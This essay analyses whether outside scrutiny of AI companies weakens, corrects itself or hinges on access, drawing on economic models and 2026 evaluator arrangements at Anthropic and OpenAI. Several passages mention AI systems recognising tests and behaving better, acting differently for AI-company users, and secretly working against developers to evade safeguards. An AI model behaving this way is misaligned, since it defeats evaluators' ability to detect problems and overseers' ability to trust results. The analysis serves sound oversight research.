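Investors may be slow to notice that conditions have changed. Those who believe that 15% of firms are bad don't check strong reports, even though they expect about 10% of all firms to be bad and have strong reports. If the true share of bad firms has risen to 40%, then 28% of all firms are bad and have strong reports. Povel and colleagues use this delay to explain why fraud might peak at the end of a boom, even if investors are perfectly rational.

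Cheaper checks can increase fraud. If investors believe that 8% of firms are bad, halving the cost of a check raises the share of bad firms that commit fraud from about 65% to 100%. Investors use the cheaper checks on firms with weak reports, which gives bad firms a stronger reason to fake strong ones. More accurate reports can also increase fraud, for a similar reason.

A system card resembles the free report in this model. If outsiders investigate only the companies whose cards look worrying, a company with something to hide has more reason to make its card look good. The comparison is imperfect because investors are looking for good investments rather than fraud, whereas a journalist might be most interested in a suspiciously clean record.

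Regulators may relax in good times too. *The Stock Market Response to a "Regulatory Sine Curve"* (Sun, Tam and Young, 2020), a Federal Reserve discussion paper, counts articles about financial regulation in three American newspapers from 1900 onward. Coverage was generally higher in recessions. After 1985, coverage of enforcement had a correlation of −0.60 with economic growth. Because these figures measure press coverage, they may partly reflect what editors like to print in a recession.

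In Sun and colleagues' model, regulators investigate less in good times because investigations are less likely to succeed. A firm with plenty of cash can cover up false accounts, which lowers the detection rate. Managers understand this and cheat more in good times. Sun and colleagues assumed the difference in detection rates and didn't derive it.

In the model calibrated to data, managers with poor results inflate them in 6% of cases in good times and 4% in bad times. The chance of detection in a given quarter is 2.4% in good times and 3.7% in bad times. Multiplying the two rates gives between 0.14% and 0.15% in both periods. Someone who counted only newly caught cheating would therefore see almost no difference, although cheating is 50% more common in good times.

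In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a similar decline in safety measures at organizations that run hazardous operations. He argued that managers, who have to divide resources between production and protection, spend more on protection after a serious accident. As years pass without another, they find protection easier to cut, because production brings visible returns while protection only prevents things from happening. In his account, the defenses weaken until the next accident. Reason relied largely on case studies of accidents, which can't show how many organizations stayed careful through long quiet periods.

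*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same worry about people who supervise AI systems inside a company. As their trust grows over time, they check less, and economic pressure also favors weaker oversight. The paper argues against taking human oversight for granted, but it doesn't measure how fast that oversight declines.

If Reason's account applies to AI companies, their own protection could weaken just as outsiders stop looking. The base rate would rise while the investigator in the earlier example still estimated it at one in seven. This is the most worrying part of the case for decay, because the outsiders' error would grow over time and nothing they were doing would reveal it.

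### How well the Grossman–Stiglitz model fits AI companies

Most parts of the 1980 model have some counterpart in the scrutiny of AI companies:

| In the 1980 model | For AI companies | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden value that traders can pay to learn | Hidden facts about a model or a company's conduct | Good, except that the company can refuse access |
| Informed traders | Outside investigators | Partial, since there are few of them and many earn a salary whatever they find |
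| Uninformed traders | Customers, regulators and other investigators | Good |
| The price | Published findings, news coverage and reputation | Poor |
| Noise from random supply | Hype, rumors and incidents that reveal little about the real risk | Loose |
| Trading profits | Grants, bounties, publications and readers | Poor |

The most important difference between scrutiny and trading is that no price reveals what investigators find. Informed traders reveal information when they trade, whether or not they want to. An investigator can keep a finding secret or agree to leave it out of a report, so others can free-ride on it only after it is published. Uninformed traders in the model also know how many others have paid for research, whereas the public often can't tell whether a lack of reported problems at an AI company follows many investigations or none. Google and Meta have share prices, but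 these mainly reflect expected profits, and a flaw that would harm third parties may hardly affect share prices.

The other large difference is that the company can react. In the 1980 model, the hidden value stays the same whether or not anybody studies it, but an AI company that expects an investigation can fix a problem, conceal it or restrict access. The AI system might react as well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluators need to allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A system that recognized a test and behaved better during it would lower the detection rate.

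One feature of the 1980 model does carry over to the inspection game and the stopping example: less stays hidden when investigation is cheaper. In the 1980 model, the cost of research determines how much uninformed traders still don't know. In the inspection game, the investigator's cost and reward determine how often companies break the rule. In the stopping example, they determine how likely a problem has to be before anyone looks for it.

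No published work appears to apply Grossman and Stiglitz's model to the scrutiny of AI companies. Bova and colleagues come closest to the wider argument, but in their model regulators lose interest because they see companies behaving well, and nobody free-rides on a published finding. The full case that scrutiny weakens combines mechanisms that economists have modeled separately, and how strongly they would reinforce one another is still a guess.

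## The case that scrutiny corrects itself

The 1980 model behind the argument for decay also supports a counterargument. Grossman and Stiglitz called its outcome an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". If some traders stop looking for information, more is left to discover, and whoever looks next gains more. On this view, a decline in the scrutiny of AI companies would eventually stop by itself. Nobody appears to have made this whole argument about AI companies, but economists, evaluators and supporters of corporate disclosure have each made parts of it.

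### Why looking pays again

In the worked example, research was worth more than three times its cost when no traders were informed, so the first trader to resume it would make a large profit. Grossman and Stiglitz also proved that their market with noise has only one equilibrium, so traders can't get stuck in another where nobody does research even though it would be profitable.

Something similar could happen with AI companies. If outsiders stopped investigating and the companies grew careless, the share of cases with a hidden problem would rise back above the investigator's 16% threshold, and a journalist who noticed would have little competition for the story.

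But scrutiny corrects itself only if somebody notices that more is needed. In the 1980 model, traders learn how prices relate to value by watching the same market many times. Outsiders have seen only a few generations of advanced AI systems, and once they have stopped searching, it may take a visible incident to make them start again. Scrutiny would then correct itself only after the public had suffered $50 million of harm that a $0.4 million search might have prevented.

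Investor scrutiny can correct a company's behavior only after serious damage, as it did with BP's 2010 oil spill. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, present the case as a success for investor scrutiny because shareholders pressed BP to disclose its liabilities and the company changed its strategy. By then, 4.9 million barrels of oil had leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. The spill cost BP $65 billion in cleanup and settlements, and the company's market value fell by 55%. Investors reacted as the self-correction argument predicts, but only after the damage was done. Such a delay is more tolerable when a company can pay for the damage than when the damage is irreversible.

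### When less searching is sensible

Some declines in scrutiny don't need correcting. Once the chance of a problem falls below the public's threshold of 0.8%, the money spent on scrutiny would do more good elsewhere.

Spending can also fall without much loss of information. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of HELM, a large set of tests for language models that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Running it on 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Other researchers later cut the computing it required by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. The article adds that AI companies, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models.

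Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that not every AI tool needs independent verification. A model might need it when screening job applicants but not when drafting emails.

This argument is sound but limited, because investigators in the example stop at 16%, not 0.8%. It also assumes a fixed base rate, but problems may be rare because companies expect a search.

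Cutting back on searches is efficient only if problems would stay rare without them, for instance because engineers have learned to build safer systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies which expect a search leave a serious problem in 0.5% of cases. Each search then costs $0.4 million and prevents $0.25 million of harm on average, so it looks wasteful. But if problems would appear in 5% of cases without searches, ending the searches would save $0.4 million per case and cost the public $2.5 million.

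### Larger harms and larger rewards

The investigator's threshold is cost divided by reward, so a larger reward can make up for rarer problems. If more capable AI systems can do more damage, discovering a flaw in one should be worth more. Raising the reward tenfold, to $25 million, lowers the threshold from 16% to 1.6% (0.4/25). Cutting the cost tenfold instead has the same effect (0.04/2.5).

This makes the early stopping in the previous example much less likely. An investigator who starts with the same belief, Beta(1, 4), would now stop after 58 clean results instead of two. If the true base rate were 30%, the chance of 58 clean results in a row would be about one in a billion, compared with 49% for two.

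The two changes have different effects on the public, though:

| | Investigator stops below | Public wants a search above | Largest expected harm per case that the investigator leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: harm of $50 million | 16% | 0.8% | $8 million |
| Harm and reward both ten times larger | 1.6% | 0.08% | $8 million |
| Search ten times cheaper | 1.6% | 0.08% | $0.8 million |
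| Harm ten times larger, reward unchanged | 16% | 0.08% | $80 million |

The last column shows the investigator's threshold multiplied by the harm. When the harm and the reward grow together, investigators look for rarer problems, but those problems are worse, so the public faces as much expected damage as before. Cheaper searches reduce the expected damage. If the harm grows and the reward doesn't, the public is much worse off.

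It is hard to see how rewards could grow in proportion to the largest harms, since nobody could pay an investigator 5% of the value of preventing human extinction. Anthropic warned of harms on this scale in its filing to sell shares to the public, which lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Still, some evidence suggests that demand grows with the stakes. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and expected this to continue as AI became more capable and more dangerous. It was converting from a nonprofit project to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, so it had a reason to be optimistic about its market. It was also setting up a team to sell AI monitoring products. Companies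 that buy such products are paying for safety, but not for outsiders to investigate and publish.

### Cheaper investigation

In the 1980 model's worked example, halving the cost of research from 0.1 to 0.05 raises informativeness from 0.78 to 0.89 and the informed share from 37.5% to 58%.

AI tools may be reducing the effort that scrutiny takes. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program in which one AI model holds long simulated conversations with the model under test and another scores the results. Anthropic says researchers can use it to test many ideas about a model's behavior with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Britain's AI Security Institute has used Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

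Lowering the cost of a search helps less if the search also misses more. If the cost and the detection rate both fall to a tenth, the threshold goes back to 0.04/(2.5 × 0.1), or 16%. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives some reason to worry about detection. In its experiments, giving Petri's auditor access to a codebase sometimes made it draw out less of the behavior it was looking for, and giving it transcripts of the tested model's past behavior brought no convincing benefit. This suggests that a clean result depends partly on how the investigator set up the test, though it doesn't show that Petri usually misses problems.

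Companies can use free tools too. Anthropic has run Petri on each of its new models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the company fixes the problems it finds this way before release, the public benefits, but an outsider who runs the same tests afterward is less likely to discover anything new.

Some of the other tools require access that most outsiders lack. *AuditBench* (2026) tests automated investigators on models with deliberately hidden behaviors. An investigator model works until it has written 25,000 tokens (fragments of text, about a very short book's worth), then makes ten guesses about what the tested model is hiding. Some versions of the investigator can read or alter the tested model's internal activity. Outsiders who can only send requests through an API can't do this, however cheap the software becomes.

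Meanwhile, thorough testing has become more expensive. The Hugging Face article reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on each of nine sets of tasks. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so reliable results need repeated runs, and eight runs would cost about $320,000. The methods that shrank HELM by a factor of 100 or more shrink agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The article concludes that lack of money now stops academics, government institutes and journalists before lack of technical ability does.

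*The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that running a model of a given ability gets cheaper while the overall cost of testing models rises. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. Investigators could therefore save a lot of money by waiting until a system is cheap to test, but by then many other people can afford to use it, including for harm.

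Better models also make old tests less useful. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing them gets more expensive as models improve, because few experts can write hard enough questions and training more takes years. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Some testers also told Axios that they had days rather than weeks with a new model and shared one connection with a cap on its use.

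AI has made it much cheaper to ask a model many questions, but reliably judging the newest systems is still expensive. The argument from falling costs is more convincing for older models, and for behavior that shows up in conversation, than for what the most capable agents might do over several days.

### Donors and governments that act early

Payment by results matters less to nonprofit evaluators, many of which exist because donors expected AI to become dangerous. Apollo Research (2024) started in 2023 to study the possible future danger of AI systems deceiving their developers about their goals. One of its first projects was to demonstrate that a language model under pressure could deceive its users.

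Some governments have also acted early. Kalkar and colleagues list American bills on independent verification organizations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems. Ohio legislators proposed voluntary licenses in December 2025. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 to study the idea, and Connecticut approved a pilot program in May. All of this came before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. This is decent evidence that legislators don't always wait for a spectacular incident, although less famous incidents may have influenced them.

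These early measures were modest. Illinois went further in July with a law requiring large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028. California's September law, passed after the attack, sets up a system for approving verifiers but doesn't require any company to use one.

Scrutiny motivated by expected danger lasts only as long as people expect danger. Quiet years would probably lower that expectation too, though more slowly. If a few donors with similar views provide most of the money, several evaluators could lose their funding together. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Bak-Coleman is openly hostile to warnings about human extinction, but the point about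 concentrated funding holds whether or not those warnings are right.

Such donors also mainly fund investigations of the dangers they expect. Kalkar and colleagues observe that plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks and give little attention to everyday harms. One kind of investigation could therefore be generously funded while very little of another is done.

### Leaving more of the work to investors

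Investors already spend a lot of their own money studying companies. In *AI regulation*, O'Reilly (2025) suspects that forcing AI companies to disclose more would let investors oversee them far more extensively than any central auditing agency could. In terms of the 1980 model, disclosure would make research cheaper, and share prices would reflect some of what investors learned.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a plan for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Since 2023, public companies have had to report important cyberattacks within four business days. The paper proposes a similar rule for AI incidents, a section on AI in every annual report, and an end to the exemptions that let huge companies stay private. Companies would have to disclose anything "material", meaning anything a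 reasonable investor would consider important.

To show the need for disclosure rules, one study collected 7,856 filings about AI that public companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified the 7,440 filings that had enough text. About 67% of these were positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral, and few mentioned safety. This suggests that companies mostly announce good news when they can choose what to disclose, though the count doesn't measure how many bad events went unreported. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time and didn't have to file.

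Anthropic's move toward going public in October 2026 gives an early idea of the information investors would receive. Its filing devotes 69,800 words to risks, about 30% of the total. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing treats harms as costs to Anthropic's shareholders rather than to everyone else. The filing mentions people relying too much on AI only once and doesn't mention workers losing their skills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI quite a lot.

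The SEC is checking what AI companies tell investors, and its enforcement chief has said that inaccurate statements could lead to action. But earlier staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal on AI disclosure were not SEC rules (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026).

Better rules wouldn't remove the difference between what investors lose and what the public loses. Suppose a hidden problem would do $50 million of harm and courts would make the company pay a fifth of that, or $10 million. A shareholder who owns 1% of the company would lose $100,000, too little to justify spending $400,000 to look for the problem. A trader who bets against the shares can profit from publishing bad news, but only if the news moves the price. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so a $10 million loss would hardly matter to its investors.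 Index funds, which buy every company on a list, have even less reason to study any one of them.

Tomei and colleagues, who favor using insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investor research to govern AI, don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Their formula for an AI investment's value subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected private return, and leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it.

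Investors would probably be best at finding problems large enough to threaten a company's profits, such as a flaw that drives away its biggest customers. Even then, they may not be able to make the company change. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special share, so other shareholders who were unhappy could sell their stock but couldn't outvote the founders.

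## The case that access and independence matter more than incentives

A third view is that enough people are willing to investigate AI companies, but the companies decide how much outside investigators can learn and publish. Even a well-funded investigator with a strong motive can't examine records that a company won't share, or publish a report that the company has the right to block.

Enough people currently seem willing to investigate AI companies. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026, or more than ten a month. METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months. But AI was constantly in the news during these years, so this is weak evidence about how many people would keep investigating if coverage declined.

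### When a bigger reward doesn't help

The investigator in the earlier examples spends $0.4 million on a search and gains $2.5 million from a finding. Suppose a fifth of cases have a serious problem, but most of the evidence is in internal records, so an outsider has only a 10% chance of finding it. A search then earns an average of $50,000 before costs. To break even, the investigator needs either a reward of $20 million or enough access to raise the detection rate to 80%. If all the evidence is in internal records, an outsider's detection rate is zero and no reward is large enough.

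The attack on Hugging Face may be a real example of limited access keeping outsiders from finding a problem. Outsiders have often tested a model only shortly before its release, using the final checkpoint (the version saved at the end of training). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on facts that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all of its agents.

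Apollo wants companies to use embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. It is trying to become one, so it gains if companies accept the argument. Still, a test just before release can't prevent an incident that happened months earlier.

Access can also reveal smaller discrepancies between what a company says publicly and privately. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement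 wasn't exactly false, but it sounded more confident than the private one, and an outsider without access could have discovered this only through a leak.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most outside assessments of advanced AI relied on public information and on products anyone could use. When companies granted more access, they usually negotiated a separate contract each time, and the public rarely saw the terms. The companies could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published.

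Brundage and colleagues want auditors to say how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. At AAL-1, which was the best existing practice at the time, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

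AAL-3 auditors take even less for granted, and AAL-4 auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically or organizationally possible yet. Even in the most thorough audit now available, auditors therefore have to assume that the company is at least partly honest, which is a large assumption if the audit is meant to test its honesty.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Continuing access to a company is therefore much more valuable than a single good audit.

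The paper has authors from METR, Apollo and AVERI, which all do this kind of work and would probably get more of it if companies followed the recommendations. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but it matters less for the claim that most assessors had only public access, since groups that promote themselves as experts have little reason to understate what they could see.

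### What the companies promised in autumn 2026

After a summer of incidents with AI agents, companies began to offer evaluators more access. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge.

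Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic describes it, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker promise than Amodei's, because a company could work with an outside auditor and still show that auditor very little.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun providing the access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and office space. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that, according to the announcement, Anthropic gives them roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams and encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's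 reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR's first assessment covers bad behavior in a single training run,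 where METR can set its own priorities. The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to broader access.

### The terms against the Forum's five conditions

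AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared six days after the two pledges. Several signatories work for groups that companies have since embedded or named as evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they were partly setting out the terms they wanted for themselves. The letter lists five minimum conditions, and the companies meet some of them much better than others:

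| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators who control what they write and receive no reward that depends on their findings | Evaluators should hold no Anthropic equity; METR takes free model use but no payment | Apollo publishes its own reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organizations with different expertise, free to report disagreements | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in early discussions | Four organizations, each with its own focus |
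| Openness about methods, access and findings, with time-limited redaction for a few specific reasons | No veto for Anthropic; redaction in narrow categories, which METR can criticize | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Donors pay METR's staff, but Anthropic provides access voluntarily | OpenAI provides access voluntarily, and Apollo's assessment ends after four months |
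| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected resources for each assessment |

Goodfire is the hardest case for the first condition. It studies the internal workings of AI models, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main audience for its findings, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. But he also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, so it doesn't seem desperate to please the company. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is only partly independent scrutiny.

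The second condition is the easiest to meet, since both companies have chosen several organizations with different specialties. Several evaluators help less if each sees a different part of the company, because none can then check another's conclusions.

The two companies differ more on openness. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can't find a record of this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. OpenAI could defend the rule as a way to keep rumors out of a technical report, but the rule also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that outsiders can get only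 by being on site.

Neither company can redact a finding just because it is unflattering, but both can remove evidence behind it. The letter wouldn't clearly prevent this, because its signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, security and public safety. An AI company can describe much of its most important evidence in those terms.

The fourth condition is the weakest point of both arrangements. METR's donors would presumably keep paying its staff if Anthropic objected to a report, but they can't provide access that Anthropic refuses to give. The letter explicitly covers lawsuits and loss of funding, but a company could punish an evaluator more quietly by choosing a different one next time.

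Anthropic's terms are close to what the signatories wanted on the fifth condition, while OpenAI's are clearly narrower. Narrow access can still be useful, because six people with a specific question and the right records may learn more in four months than they would by browsing the company's systems. But OpenAI decides which records to offer, so the six could easily miss a problem outside the agreed subject.

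### The dispute over METR

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Bank supervisors also have legal authority, whereas METR can publish an alarming report but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

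Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also accepts free use of models, which is worth a lot of money even if METR would never resell it.

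The argument about METR's other funding is less direct. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and that program gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Even if nobody expected this, METR has some reason not to upset people close to its supporters.

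Gyges also objects that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. A small team can answer a specific question well, as this one arguably did, but it can't keep watch over a company of that size.

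METR doesn't seem to have answered Gyges directly, but its published reviews are a partial reply. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the small sample and the wording of a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes, none to the conclusions. But the review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

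METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Any friendships between the two organizations haven't stopped METR from publicly criticizing Anthropic on important questions.

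These reviews can't show whether METR would have been harsher if it had depended less on the company. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for strong relationships with companies affected the project's design, including an option for companies to make a "silent exit". It sent companies the draft a week before publication as a notice, not a request for approval, and then made only minor edits. But it had also left out some interesting supporting details without marking every omission.

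The influence of friendship and future access on evaluators is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the additional problems that access lets them find. Suppose an outsider with ordinary access finds 10% of problems and publishes all of them, while an embedded evaluator finds 80% and publishes half. The public learns about 40% of the problems from the embedded evaluator, four times as many as from the outsider. These figures are invented, and the comparison is less favorable to the embedded evaluator if the withheld half is the most serious. That could easily happen, since the most damaging findings put the relationship at greatest risk. METR's record suggests that embedded evaluators don't withhold everything, but nobody outside can measure how much they do withhold.

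### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of this access useful. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator may understand a company very well while the public cannot check the evaluator's conclusions.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that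 wants the industry to slow down, but removing the information also protects Anthropic's commercial interests.

The assessment is an imperfect test of the October promises because METR began the work in August, before it had employee-like access, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it later announced. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Future reports may contain more evidence, but METR did list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss in this one, which at least lets readers see how much they are taking on trust.

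The more evidence a company removes from the published report, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgment. Independence therefore matters most when the evaluator has deep access but can't publish much of what it saw. If METR could publish everything, its staff's friendships with Anthropic employees would hardly matter, because critics could check its work.

Auditors also need the skills to use the access they get. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving auditors a million documents was no better than giving them none, because they can't get anything done either way. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. But he also worries that auditors who go for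 drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticize them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called embedding auditors in companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

An evaluator embedded in an AI company who tests a model from an employee's account might also see slightly better behavior than the public does. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but told them that different people were using them. When told that the user worked at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically, though the effects were small on average.

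Even solid evidence may not change what a company does. The Belfer Center study identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly credited to the finding. Of a larger set of 211 findings, 40 had a documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, so the true response rate is probably higher than 14%. Outsiders can't tell how much higher, which supports Gyges's complaint that evaluators have no authority. Deeper access would help evaluators find more problems without obliging companies to fix them.

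### Decline without anyone leaving

The argument from incentives predicts that investigators will stop looking when they find too little. If access matters more, scrutiny could decline even while every investigator keeps working. Suppose outsiders complete 100 investigations a year, 20 of the cases involve a serious problem, and good access lets investigators find 80% of those, or 16. If companies then restrict access until the detection rate drops to 10%, investigators find only two. Donors are still paying for 100 investigations and the companies are no safer, but they appear safer because investigators found 14 fewer problems.

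The two kinds of decline could also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, with a detection rate of 10%, each search earns an average of $50,000 but costs $400,000. Investigators who depend on results would then give up because companies had stopped showing them where to look, though it would appear that they gave up because there was little left to find.

Companies have several reasons to restrict access in a quiet period. Embedded evaluators take up employees' time, might leak secrets and might find something embarrassing. Refusing to let outsiders in right after a serious incident makes a company look as if it has something to hide, but after a few calm years, customers and politicians may not notice if it lets an agreement end. OpenAI wouldn't have to cancel anything, since Apollo's assessment ends after four months and METR's first one covers a single training run. Anthropic promised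 ongoing access and would have to openly break that promise to end it, which should make ending it somewhat harder.

Companies might instead keep giving evaluators access when oversight appears to work. A company with few problems has less to fear from evaluators and might welcome a chance to prove that it is safe. Employees who have worked beside METR for years might also come to see its presence as normal. Anthropic's arrangement is less than two months old and OpenAI's less than three weeks, so nobody has seen whether either would last through a period with few problems. The prediction that companies would withdraw access is plausible, but it is based on their motives rather than on anything they have done so far under these agreements.

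Evaluators could also become less independent while their access stayed the same. Over several years they make friends at the company, apply for jobs there and get used to its way of thinking. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to protect independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

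A loss of independence would be harder to notice than a loss of access. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and METR can object to a redaction. But evaluators who have slowly come to trust a company probably don't realize they would once have asked harder questions, so they can't warn anyone.

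## Does scrutiny of AI companies rise and fall with visible incidents?

If outsiders investigate AI companies mainly when problems are visible, scrutiny should rise after an incident and fall in years without one. If scrutiny is self-correcting, it should also rise after an incident, but some investigators should return before a disaster because careless companies leave more problems to find. If scrutiny depends mostly on access, an incident should mainly change what companies let outsiders see.

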